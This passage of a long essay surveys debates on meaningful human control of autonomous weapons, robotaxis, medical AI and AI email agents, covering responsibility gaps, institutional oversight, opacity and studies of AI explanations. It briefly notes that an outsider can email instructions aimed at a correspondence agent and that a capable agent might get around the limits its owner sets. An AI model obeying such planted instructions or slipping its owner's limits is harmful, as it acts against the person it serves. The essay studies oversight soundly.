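An army can make these choices in its planning rather than leave them to one soldier's conscience. Roorda (2015), in *NATO’s Targeting Process*, argues that the alliance's procedure for choosing targets already puts people in control of weapons that find targets by themselves. He thinks critics overlook this because they look at the weapon and forget the planning. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) likewise observes that the debate usually focuses on the operator and the weapon during use.

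NATO's political leaders set the goals of a campaign and approve broad types of target. Military staff then work through six phases:

1. They analyse the commander's goals.
2. They identify targets, check that attacking them would be lawful, and rank them.
3. They compare the weapons and other means available.
4. The commander assigns a means to each target.
5. A unit plans the mission in detail and carries it out.
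6. The staff assess the results, which feed into the next round.

The fifth phase contains what Roorda calls the "point of no return", after which nobody can influence the direct violent effects. For a sniper, this point comes when she pulls the trigger. For a cruise missile that its operators can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch. For a weapon that searches an area for tanks, it comes at launch.

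Whoever lets the process go past this point has to know the current situation, how the weapon will work, how things may change before it strikes, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and her orders require. If she isn't convinced that the effects will be lawful, she must postpone or cancel the attack. She can make the judgement easier, for instance by shrinking the area, sealing it off or shortening the mission.

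Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that a procedure can enable commanders to assess such weapons. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, who expects these weapons to add to the demands on a general's "already taxed mental capacity". The military advantage of speed may also affect how much human judgement an army thinks it needs.

Roorda anticipates part of this reply. He says commanders and their staff should be reasonably familiar with how a weapon would respond, and he notices a paradox: the more sophisticated the weapon, the more a commander may restrict it, because she doesn't understand what it will do. The procedure works well for a commander who knows she doesn't understand the weapon, since her doubts make her cautious. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also worry about a commander who overrates the weapon. Convinced that its effects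 will be lawful, she can follow every step in good conscience and still use it in conditions it can't handle. Something other than her own confidence has to check her understanding, such as an exercise in which she sees the weapon fail. Their reply refutes the claim that existing procedures are enough, but it leaves open that better training and procedures could be.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also object that control at the planning stage is of little help with targets of opportunity, which turn up during an operation. NATO doctrine supports them. As Roorda describes it, staff must collect more information about such a target and nominate it before anyone attacks. Nobody can do this with a weapon that searches for tanks after launch. Roorda sensibly suggests limiting operations that lead to such situations, but this would mean giving up much of what the weapon is for.

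### When the deployer fails to foresee something

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it" (quoted in a University of Pennsylvania presentation, 2021).

The risk grows with the length of the mission. Suppose that a tractor has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of entering the anti-tank weapon's area in any given hour, and that each hour is independent of the others. The risk is then 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%, over nine hours, and about 21% over a full day. A deployer who knows this can choose a one-hour mission, but she also has to know the hourly risk, which can change. If shelling has driven the farmers indoors by day and they now plough at night, her precaution of attacking at night has increased the risk.

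An industrial robot that welds car doors inside a locked cage is at the other extreme. Even if nobody could stop it in the middle of a weld, it could hit only what the factory allows in the cage. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists controlling the context, understanding the weapon and understanding the environment as ways to make an autonomous weapon more predictable. Most of the robot's predictability comes from the cage, which keeps the environment from changing.

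An AI agent that answers letters is not confined in this way. Its owner might tell it to accept any speaking invitation for June, without foreseeing that one will come from a company her employer is suing. She can add a rule afterwards, but the agent will already have accepted that invitation on her behalf.

### When somebody acts in bad faith

Wood assumes that the people who build and deploy these systems are at least trying to obey the law. If we assumed bad faith, he says, no rules would matter and discussing control would be pointless. He overlooks the many people who are neither conscientious nor indifferent to rules. They are in a hurry or under pressure to cut costs, and rules with inspections and penalties exist largely for them.

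The assumption that deployers act in good faith matters more for whether these systems should be permitted than for whether people can control them. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy a village is in control of it if it does what she intends. A deployer's good faith also doesn't stop other people from interfering. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio say that direct conscious control is preferable when outsiders may take over our behaviour and turn it against us. An enemy can disguise a lorry as a tank, and a stranger can send an email with instructions for the correspondence agent rather than its owner.

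Limits set in advance also work better for a factory robot than for an AI agent. A factory owner may remove the robot's cage to speed up production, but an inspector can see that it is gone, and the robot does not read messages that could mislead it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an AI agent's owner thought about its limits or accepted the defaults.

### When nobody can state the limits

The robot's task has a clear end and is fully described by the number and position of the welds on a door. Futurium's *The Interposition Problem* describes a more open-ended task, in which a user tells an AI agent to "handle my inbox for the week". The agent judges a message urgent and sends a reply that commits her to a meeting, a payment or a public position. She did not make that decision herself, although she authorised the agent.

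Wood could answer that she shouldn't have given it such a task. He thinks that programs shouldn't be open-ended, and that responsible use requires narrow limits of place and time. He also excludes systems that learn in the field, which is awkward because his cleverer thermostat seems to do that. His view therefore implies that people should narrow a general AI agent's task before they use it, not that such an agent is under control.

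But narrow limits of place and time suit a weapon better than an agent that handles correspondence, because an inbox has no physical location and the agent can accept forty invitations in a minute. The owner can set other limits that work more like the welding arm's cage. She can give the agent no access to her bank account, let it reply only to addresses on a list, or let it write drafts but not send them. These limits hold however the agent interprets a message, provided that it can't find a way around them, which is a riskier assumption about a capable agent than about a welding arm.

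Much of what she wants to prevent depends on what a message means, and she can state those limits only in words. "Don't commit me to anything important" leaves the agent to judge what is important. An agenda of the kind Baum and colleagues propose would give it better guidance, but the agent would still have to apply that guidance to letters she has never seen. In Wood's terms, she has offloaded part of her will. If she limits the agent to writing drafts, it can't commit her to anything, but she has to read every letter before it goes out. She might approve them as readily as Wood's analyst approves targets.

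## The view that human control is the wrong demand

An owner who approves forty drafts without reading them controls her agent in name only, and the views described so far differ on what she would have to do to really control it. Other writers think the demand for human control is misplaced. Some find the phrase "meaningful human control" too unclear to guide a designer or an owner. Others challenge one of the main reasons for demanding control, the fear that nobody will be responsible for what learning machines do. Still others would ask less of individuals and more of institutions. These sceptics doubt that the demand, as people usually make it, identifies the real problem, but hardly any of them want machines without human control.

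### Whether the phrase tells anyone what to do

The philosopher Scott Robbins examines the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word. "Meaningful" could describe the human, which raises the question of who is fit to be in control. Robbins considers himself a fully capable adult, but he could not supervise software that reads X-rays because he lacks the knowledge.

"Meaningful" could also describe the control. The United States revoked Eyal Weizman's visa waiver after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat. The analyst on the case did not know why, and said that finding out would require fifteen years of detailed travel history. A person was in charge but had no basis for judging whether the algorithm was right. "Meaningful" could also refer to what matters in life, such as which films deserve to be made. In 2021, Warner Brothers signed a deal with a company whose AI advises on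 which films to finance.

"Human" is just as ambiguous. It could describe a style of control, as when chess commentators dismiss a move because no human would play it. Robbins reads the tracking condition this way, since a system could satisfy it without anyone taking part in a particular decision. (This leaves out the tracing condition.)

More often, "human" refers to whoever should have control, which could be the designer, the operator, the government or the person affected by the system. Robbins cycles through his city and often looks drivers in the eye to make sure they have seen him. He can't do this with a self-driving car, and making eye contact with the passenger doesn't help. He has lost some control over his safety, although he was never supposed to control the car.

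People can control a system's training data, its inputs, its outputs or where anyone may use it. Researchers found one skin cancer program to be at least as good as dermatologists. But among the 2,436 training images for which skin colour was available, only ten showed darker skin, and only one of those showed the darkest tone. Knowing this gives a doctor more control without any new button or veto, because she can give the program's answer less weight when her patient has dark skin.

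Robbins would therefore have people specify, for each system:

- who should have control, and what abilities and qualifications they need;
- what each of them controls, from the training data to the decision to allow the system at all;
- what each of them has to know in order to use that control;
- which inputs and outputs are out of bounds.

Robbins would exclude some outputs because nobody can check them. If software labels a prisoner "high risk" and he stays in prison, nobody can find out whether he would have committed another crime if released. Robbins also distinguishes two kinds of loan software. One applies rules that people chose, and may apply them more consistently than a tired clerk would. The other learns its own rules from past loans, so people no longer decide what makes someone a good borrower.

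A vague standard can still be useful. Courts have long managed with "reasonable care", but they apply it to a particular defendant, whereas a carmaker and a regulator can both say that a car is under meaningful human control while thinking of different people and different kinds of control. Asking Robbins's questions would reveal this difference, but not how much control each person needs. He still needs something like the tracking condition, or Wood's limits, to determine that. Robbins himself keeps the phrase "meaningful human control" and calls it critical to the ethics of AI.

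### Whether responsibility goes missing

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes the responsibility gap from two more familiar problems. The first is that someone is responsible but can't be identified. If you step in chewing gum, for example, you will probably never find out who dropped it. The second is that several people are responsible but it is very hard to work out each person's share. This was the case when the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The causes included open doors, an unstable ship and leaky bulkheads. The gap argument is that in some cases nobody is responsible.

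Himmelreich rejects the claim that the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon has no control over the harm. If she can choose between deploying it and keeping it on the ground, she controls whether it harms anyone. It doesn't matter that the weapon did something she didn't want, just as a killer isn't excused because he hoped for a different victim.

However, Himmelreich sets aside what the commander knew. In the gap argument, responsibility requires foresight as well as control. If she had no reason to expect the weapon to fire on surrendering soldiers, few people would blame her for their deaths, even though she could have kept it on the ground. His argument therefore closes the gap only for harms she could have foreseen.

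In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. Either responsibility traces back to a person, or it traces back to nobody and it is a mistake to insist that someone must be responsible. He also partly rejects the premise that machines can't be responsible, because he thinks responsibility is flexible enough to cover some of them.

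The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that "robust intuitions" call for. Tigard in effect asks people to give up those intuitions. That is reasonable when lightning kills someone, but less so when a robotaxi does, because people chose to build it and put it on the road, and are making money from it. They may all be blameless, but it still makes sense to expect one of them to explain what happened.

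Peter Königs, also a philosopher, accepts that gaps may occur but says people "need not be too concerned about them". Champagne sets out his reasoning in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* in order to attack it. Königs denies that a machine's autonomy makes its maker innocent. Anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm is to blame, however independently the machine acted, so a gap can arise only when everyone took proper care. He concludes that companies still have a reason to be careful, and that the fear that nobody will bother is unfounded.

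Champagne replies that an unproblematic responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs had anticipated this objection and says that if being a problem is part of the definition, there are no responsibility gaps. A gap in the sense used here requires that someone ought to be responsible, so Königs would have to deny that gaps exist. His view of the cases would be the same, so this part of the dispute is about the meaning of a word.

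Champagne's other objection is more serious. He argues that once a truly autonomous robot is released, nothing links its maker to what it does, so nobody can show that the maker was negligent. If the robot murdered someone, he says, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. But Champagne also accepts that training gives a machine tendencies. Like the maker of Matthias's lift, a company can be to blame for ignoring a dangerous tendency, and investigators can discover that it did so without explaining the particular killing.

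### Four gaps, and a gap in control

If blame were all that mattered, Königs would have the better of the argument. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that at least four different things can go missing:

- **Culpability.** Nobody is a fair target of blame or punishment for a harm.
- **Moral accountability.** People cannot explain to each other why they acted as they did, like a doctor who can't tell her patient why she followed the software's advice.
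- **Public accountability.** Officials cannot explain a decision to the citizens it affects, like the analyst who dealt with Weizman.
- **Active responsibility.** People who design or use a system are not aware enough, able enough or motivated enough to do what they ought to do to prevent harm.

The first three concern what has already happened, and the last concerns what people should do next. Königs's argument is about culpability. It doesn't help Weizman, who may have wanted only to know why he couldn't travel, not to see the analyst punished. It also doesn't help with the weapon whose programmers and commanders each leave part of the danger to the other, because that danger exists before anyone is hurt.

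A government could also close one gap and leave the others open. If it made a minister answer to parliament for all visa software, citizens would have somebody to question, but the minister might know no more than the analyst did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore reject single remedies and recommend designing people, institutions and machines together for meaningful human control, which is the demand that the sceptics questioned.

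The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp accept more of the sceptics' case. They think that there are no responsibility gaps, because some harms are blameless and designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. In their view, people should worry about "control gaps" instead. A machine cannot have guidance control, since it is not a moral agent, but its makers can build it to imitate how an agent with guidance control would act. There is a control gap when the machine falls so far short of this that it poses an unacceptable risk.

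A control gap can exist before any accident. Suppose a car fails to see one pedestrian in a thousand after dark, and every unseen pedestrian has so far jumped out of the way. Nobody has been harmed, so there is nothing to blame anyone for, but the car still should not be on the road. Looking for control gaps is therefore a better guide for an engineer than asking whom a court could blame. This approach resembles the tracking condition but does not assign responsibility, which fits Veluwenkamp's earlier proposal to leave that to tracing. Someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable, and looking for control gaps helps engineers with that decision no more than the tracking condition did.

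In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp calls the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". These call for different remedies, since an investigation may settle who is responsible, but fixing a control problem may require a different machine.

### Danaher's case for welcoming some gaps

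Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further than Königs and argues that some responsibility gaps are good. He starts from tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and nobody can meet both. For example, a doctor can save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. She may have good reasons for her choice, but she will still feel that she failed the other patient.

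Danaher takes his explanation of this feeling from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If I believe that I married on a Friday, and the calendar shows it was a Saturday, my old belief disappears. If I want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and choose Aruba, I may still wish I had seen New York. Williams held that conflicts between obligations are like the second case, because the obligation that loses leaves a remainder.

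Danaher says people deal with such choices in three ways. They can pretend that nothing was lost, make the decision and bear the guilt, or pass the decision to somebody else. Passing it on usually moves the distress to another person. Facebook's users, for example, don't see the worst posts because moderators look at them instead, and many moderators find the work traumatic. A machine feels no distress, so it can take over the choice with less distress overall. But people get this benefit only if they don't look for a human to hold responsible.

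Danaher adds the conditions that the choice really is tragic, that the system is reliable and takes the conflicting values into account, and that people do not delegate so often that they forget how to make moral decisions.

Di Nucci's work suggests the objection that hospital managers who divide a budget between treatments are responsible for the result, and are no less responsible if they have software do it. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who let an arbitrator divide a disputed field. Their decision to go to her may be blameless whatever she decides, and the point of using her is to separate their decision from hers about how to divide the field. He also doubts that the managers should be blamed for a tragic choice at all.

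The arbitrator can give her reasons, and a farmer who suspects a bribe may be able to challenge her ruling. Danaher, however, says that it may sometimes be better to design opaque software for tragic choices, because people have to take the burden back when the software makes its trade-offs explicit. This undermines his own conditions. If nobody can see how the software weighed the patients, nobody can tell whether it addressed the conflict or malfunctioned. The family of the patient who died has a right to know whether the death was a tragedy or a mistake, even if they have no right to see a doctor punished.

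Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, objects to passing on the remainder at all. He wants it to stay with the people who decide when and how to use force, and thinks the main challenge is to keep machines from diluting it. But he also thinks a commander can't avoid the problem by refusing to use an AI system, because she may get her hands dirty if the system could have spared civilians.

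Danaher is right that people often blame others unfairly for tragic choices. The obvious remedy is to stop blaming them, which doesn't require a machine. His argument better supports sparing the doctor distress, since she may feel guilty even if nobody accuses her. Sparing her requires software that makes the choice, but a review board could still see the software's reasons.

### Moving the burden to institutions

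If no single person can bear the responsibility, perhaps several can bear it together. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, describes a drone strike. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone flies over, its crew study the pictures and conclude that he is burying one, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Each does her part to achieve an end they share. On Miller's account, each is responsible for her own part and, jointly with the others, for the death, and the group is not a separate person who takes the blame in their place.

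This account fits the drone crew better than the makers of a learning machine. A programmer who wrote part of a vision system years earlier may never have shared a goal with the officer who deploys it. Miller does say that designers and manufacturers share responsibility if they knew that a weapon's effects would be unpredictable. Where responsibility would still be unclear, he would redesign people's jobs. An army or a company can give someone the duty of testing a system in rain or reading the incident reports, and that person is then at fault for neglecting a task that was previously nobody's job.

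Liability without fault instead makes a company pay for harm whether or not anyone was careless. Danaher suggests social insurance funds, which would compensate victims without holding any individual liable. Payment does not replace punishment, as Amoroso and Tamburrini objected about weapons, and it does not necessarily make anyone more careful. Robotaxi companies would have more reason to improve their cars if those with worse crash records paid more into the fund than if all paid the same amount per mile.

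The legal scholar Johann Laux observes that the people who oversee AI may lack the competence for the job or have incentives to do it badly, and concludes that institutions should plan for this. Democracies limit officials' terms, make them share power and justify their decisions, and let courts review what they do, rather than relying on officials to be virtuous. Laux would apply the same "institutionalised distrust" to AI's overseers.

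He also distinguishes overseers who help make a decision from those who correct it. A bank clerk who has to sign every loan is the first kind, and an auditor who reviews refusals afterwards is the second. The bank might check the clerk by having a colleague decide some of the same applications without seeing the software's advice, and check the auditor by letting rejected applicants appeal. These checks cost money, and the colleague may be as careless as the clerk, but they don't depend on one person staying alert all day.

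Most of the institutional view moves human control away from the operator instead of replacing it. A regulator who can order a company to take its cars off the road has a great deal of control over them, even if she is never inside one. Calvert's map already includes regulators and society. Miller even says that human operators should control autonomous weapons, and he would prohibit those that no operator can override. But on the institutional view, the person nearest to the machine cannot be expected to supply all the control that matters.

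Institutions can lose control too. Robbins mentions the Boeing 737 Max. The government had left much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing, which had a strong interest in passing it, and hundreds of people died. An insurance fund is the exception to the pattern, because it can replace control altogether. If its payments don't depend on safety, it will go on compensating families while nobody makes the cars safer.

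### One death on a wet road

Suppose a robotaxi is carrying a passenger through heavy rain at night. A man steps out from behind a parked van, holding a large sheet of cardboard over his head. The software classifies him as windblown rubbish, and the car brakes too late and kills him. Three months earlier, an engineer had made the cars less likely to brake for rubbish because passengers disliked the sudden stops. The company tested the change on thousands of simulated pedestrians, none of whom was carrying anything large. The regulator licensed the service without asking to see the tests.

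Robbins would not think it enough to ask whether the car was under meaningful human control. The passenger controlled the destination, the engineer controlled the braking, the company controlled the tests, and the regulator controlled the use of the streets. The man with the cardboard had no way to tell whether the car had detected him. These facts show several places where somebody could have had more control, but they don't establish who is to blame.

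Königs would ask whether anyone was careless. People do shelter under things in the rain, so the company probably should have tested for that, and whoever approved the tests deserves blame. Danaher's argument would not excuse them, because trading a pedestrian's safety for fewer sudden stops, a convenience for passengers, is not a tragic choice.

On the institutional view, the family should receive compensation without having to prove any of this. The regulator should order the company to reverse the change in every car, and should have to explain to a court or a legislature why she never asked for the tests. Miller would add that the engineer, her managers and the regulator may share responsibility for the death.

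Suppose instead that the man was wearing a costume so strange that no reasonable tester would have thought of it. For Königs, the death is then an accident for which nobody is to blame, and that is no reason for concern. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would still ask how often the cars fail to recognise people in unusual clothes. If this happens too often, the cars should come off the road, even though nobody did anything wrong. The family would still receive compensation. Robbins would still want to know how the next pedestrian can tell whether a car has detected her.

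## Whether control requires understanding the system

After the death on the wet road, the engineer can tell the family that the software classified the man as rubbish, but perhaps not why. People can understand some things about a system without understanding others, so even if the engineer can't explain the classification, it doesn't follow that nobody understood the car or that nobody controlled it.

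### Mechanism, behaviour and points of failure

Suppose a hospital uses software to detect cancer in biopsy images. Someone who knows its mechanism can say how it gets from an image to an answer. Someone who knows its behaviour can say how often it is right, and someone who knows where it fails can say which images it tends to get wrong.

Software can be accurate on average and still do badly on some kinds of cases. Suppose 90 of every 100 images show a common type of tumour and the other 10 show a rarer type. If the software gets 99% of the common type right but only 59% of the rarer type, it is still right 95% of the time overall. A doctor whose patient may have the rarer type needs to know the 59% figure. She can learn it from tests that count that type separately, without knowing how the software works.

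It may be impossible for anyone to understand how a neural network works. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if, given her nature, she cannot know everything about it that matters for judging it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* explains how this applies to neural networks, which spread each feature over many nodes, with each node helping to represent many features. An engineer who can look up every number in the network may therefore find nothing that corresponds to a feature such as "irregular cell border".

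Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, distinguish the opacity of a neural network's calculations from company secrecy and from users' lack of technical training. A court can order a company to open its files, and a doctor can study some computer science, but the calculations would still be impossible to follow.

### What each view requires people to know

The view that a person must decide on each serious act, or be able to stop it, requires the most of the operator. She has to recognise a mistake in time to act, so she must know where the system fails. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want the machine to give reasons for each target it suggests, which would tell her something about how it works.

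The tracing condition requires somebody to be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it has, and that she is answerable for them, but she need not be able to follow its calculations. The tracking condition is more demanding than it looks. People can test for tracking without looking inside the system, by changing one thing at a time, but somebody has to think of the right thing to change, such as the snow in the background of wolf photos.

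On Wood's account, a deployer has to foresee what a system will do within the limits she sets, so she needs to know its behaviour and weaknesses. Tight limits reduce how much she has to know. If a welding robot's arm can only hit its cage, nobody needs to understand why it swung left. Robbins would ask what each person needs to know for her own task. A regulator may need test results, while someone refused a loan may need the reason for the refusal.

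None of these views requires anyone to know the whole mechanism. Their proponents disagree about whether people can learn enough about a system's behaviour and failures to control it without knowing how it works.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London thinks people can often control a system without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Good evidence that these drugs helped was enough to justify using them.

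London adds that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this made cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In his view, medical theories are often less dependable than careful tests of whether a treatment works.

London therefore objects to a general preference for models that people can read. Suppose an opaque program finds 95 of every 100 tumours and a readable one finds 90 (invented figures). A hospital that chooses the readable program will miss five more tumours in every hundred, and he calls this kind of preference a "lethal prejudice". He would still restrict each program to tasks on which it has passed tests, compare it with existing care in trials, and keep checking it afterwards.

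Durán and Jongsma defend a similar position, which they call computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing a program's result if the process behind it is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. For a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, doctors could look for four kinds of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Its results agree with known solutions and with experimental data.
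- **Robustness analysis.** Its results reflect core features of the model and are not artefacts of, say, a poor simplification.
- **A track record.** The methods used to design and run it have a history of successes and failures that people can examine.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists have assessed it.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that adding an explanation solves the problem. The explanation often comes from a second program, which might colour the parts of an image that influenced the first. A doctor who relies on the colours has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque.

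They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable program reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the result and want to keep the baby safe. A reliability score or a perfect account of the mechanism would not settle which risk to take.

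### When the cases stop resembling the tests

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would exclude black boxes from highly sensitive fields such as medicine, in favour of models that people can interpret. Such a model does not need a second program to explain it, so Durán and Jongsma's objection to added explanations does not apply. They also suggest that insisting on interpretable models may defeat the purpose of using AI. Whether it does depends on how much accuracy is lost, which may vary by task. Where an interpretable model is just as accurate, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the black box.

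Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. These patients had a lower death rate because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Anyone who relied on the prediction to decide who could go home might have discharged patients who needed that care. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate but readable model, in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma.

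London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, which was all its data could support, and that hospitals should use it only for that. He is right about the network, but somebody still has to notice that this differs from predicting who would die without that care. A test on past records would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test had received the same extra care. A doctor who could see that the model treated asthma as protective would be suspicious.

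A reliable system can also become unreliable when circumstances change. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a program that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and in doubtful cases the program rightly treats their postcode as a sign of serious disease. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the program still counts the postcode, so some patients may have operations they don't need.

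If the original tests had included 3,000 independent cases and the program had made no errors, its error rate would probably have been below about 1 in 1,000. A program with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this result applies only to cases like those in the tests, and the cases changed when the factory closed.

Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new information. Even Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability depends partly on where a system is used. They note that the reliability of IBM's cancer program, Watson for Oncology, differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

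An interpretable model would not necessarily have prevented the unneeded operations. Someone would have had to notice that it used postcodes, know why they mattered and learn that the factory had closed. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal this kind of overtreatment. So an interpretable model still needs continued testing, although it gives testers a better idea of what to look for.

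### Whether the demand is a double standard

People often demand explanations from machines that they could not get from a doctor. Durán and Jongsma report that the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues reject two assumptions behind this demand: that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers, and that people can effectively inspect human decisions. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how a scanner works.

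Suppose a radiologist dismisses a shadow on a scan as an old scar. A colleague can check whether the patient ever had an injury there, and can ask her what she would have said if the patient hadn't. People often rationalise their decisions, so her explanation may not describe what happened in her brain, but it is still useful because others can check it.

Software may offer no such explanation, but the hospital can test it in a way that wouldn't work on the radiologist. The hospital can remove the shadow from the image and run the program again, whereas a radiologist shown the edited image would remember the first scan. It can therefore treat people and machines equally while relying on different evidence for each.

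One reason to test software more strictly than any one doctor is that a popular program can repeat a mistake in a thousand hospitals, while a radiologist's bad habit harms only her own patients. That risk justifies more testing before anyone uses the program, though not necessarily an explanation of every result.

### Control for one purpose but not another

Humphreys worried that machine learning would push people away from the centre of science, because networks may represent the world in ways scientists cannot translate into their own concepts. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* replies that the loss depends on what scientists want to do.

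A cancer biologist who wants to explain how a tumour develops needs to know which molecules are involved and how they affect each other. She cannot learn this from a large neural network, so for that purpose she lacks "epistemic control", the ability to check a scientific method against her field's standards and to follow how it reached its result. But she can have control of the same network when she uses it to sort tumours into subtypes, because she can compare its groups with clinical and laboratory measurements.

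Scientists also make many choices around the opaque part of a system, such as which data to use and how to measure success. One common measure combines precision, the share of a program's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that it finds:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall. Suppose program A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and program B has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. With β = 1, both score 0.72. With β = 2, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.82, and with β = 0.5 the two scores swap. A scientist who worries more about missed tumours than false alarms can set β to 2 and choose B without knowing how either program works.

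This gives her influence over which program she uses, but less over any particular answer. Program B may still have learned to recognise cancer from some irrelevant mark on the images.

Machine learning can also influence scientists' aims. Neural networks predict well but reveal little about mechanisms, so biologists who adopt them may prioritize classification over explanation. Even if they checked every program carefully, the tools could still influence which questions their field pursued.

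### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Some of London's critics argue that a less accurate but interpretable program may be better for patients, because the benefit depends on how doctors interpret its results and how patients receive them. Experiments can test part of this claim by measuring whether explanations help people catch errors. If they do, people should accept more correct results and reject more wrong ones. If people accept more results of both kinds, the explanations have only made the program more persuasive.

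In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from an AI model that was right about 75% of them. Some participants also saw a written explanation. Separately, the researchers varied whether participants saw the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

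| Added to the advice | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% (not significant) |
| Separate conclusions | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |

Explanations made participants' judgements about 3 percentage points more accurate but showed no sign of helping anyone recognise wrong advice. Participants followed the advice more often, and the advice was usually right. Even the most accurate group, which saw both additions, was right only 66.9% of the time, and its members would have done better by always following the model.

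The gain therefore depends on how often the model is right. If it had been right only half the time and people had reacted in the same way, showing the separate conclusions would have lowered their accuracy by 0.6 percentage points (0.5 × 4.9 − 0.5 × 6.1 = −0.6). The experiment may have missed small effects when the advice was wrong, because each participant saw only about four wrong answers.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims to check, along with an AI model's verdicts, half of which were wrong. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict. Overall, participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the kind of explanation made no significant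 difference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same experiment and adds a direct test for reliance on wrong verdicts, which found no difference.

Explanations changed how people worked. Without them, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. People apparently read the explanations instead of some of the documents. This did no measurable harm in this study, but it might if an explanation misdescribed its source.

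Results with medical specialists are more mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, published in 2025, tested 76 dermatologists. Their average accuracy, counting melanomas and harmless moles equally, was 79.9% with the program's predictions alone and 82.7% when it also gave explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. This is good evidence that explanations can help experts, but the average doesn't show whether they rejected more wrong predictions or accepted more correct ones.

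In an experiment described in a review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a program's predictions, and 88.5% when the program also highlighted parts of the image. The further gain from highlighting was not significant. When the highlighting led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, cites a study in which explanations did improve how clinicians handled correct and incorrect recommendations overall.

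The newer results largely fit the earlier research. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions didn't improve it further. The wolf and husky experiment is an exception, because explanations lowered people's trust in a bad classifier. But those people were judging the classifier as a whole, so they could notice that it repeatedly relied on the snow. Explanations may be more useful to people testing a system than to people deciding whether to accept a single answer.

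Current explanations sometimes make users more accurate, but there is little evidence that they do so by helping users spot wrong answers. A hospital shouldn't count explanations as a safeguard unless someone has tested them and found that doctors reject more wrong answers with them than without them.

### Whether people are owed an explanation

These experiments cannot determine whether someone is entitled to an explanation. For example, Weizman's claim that he was entitled to know why an algorithm had flagged him didn't depend on whether an explanation would make the analyst more accurate.

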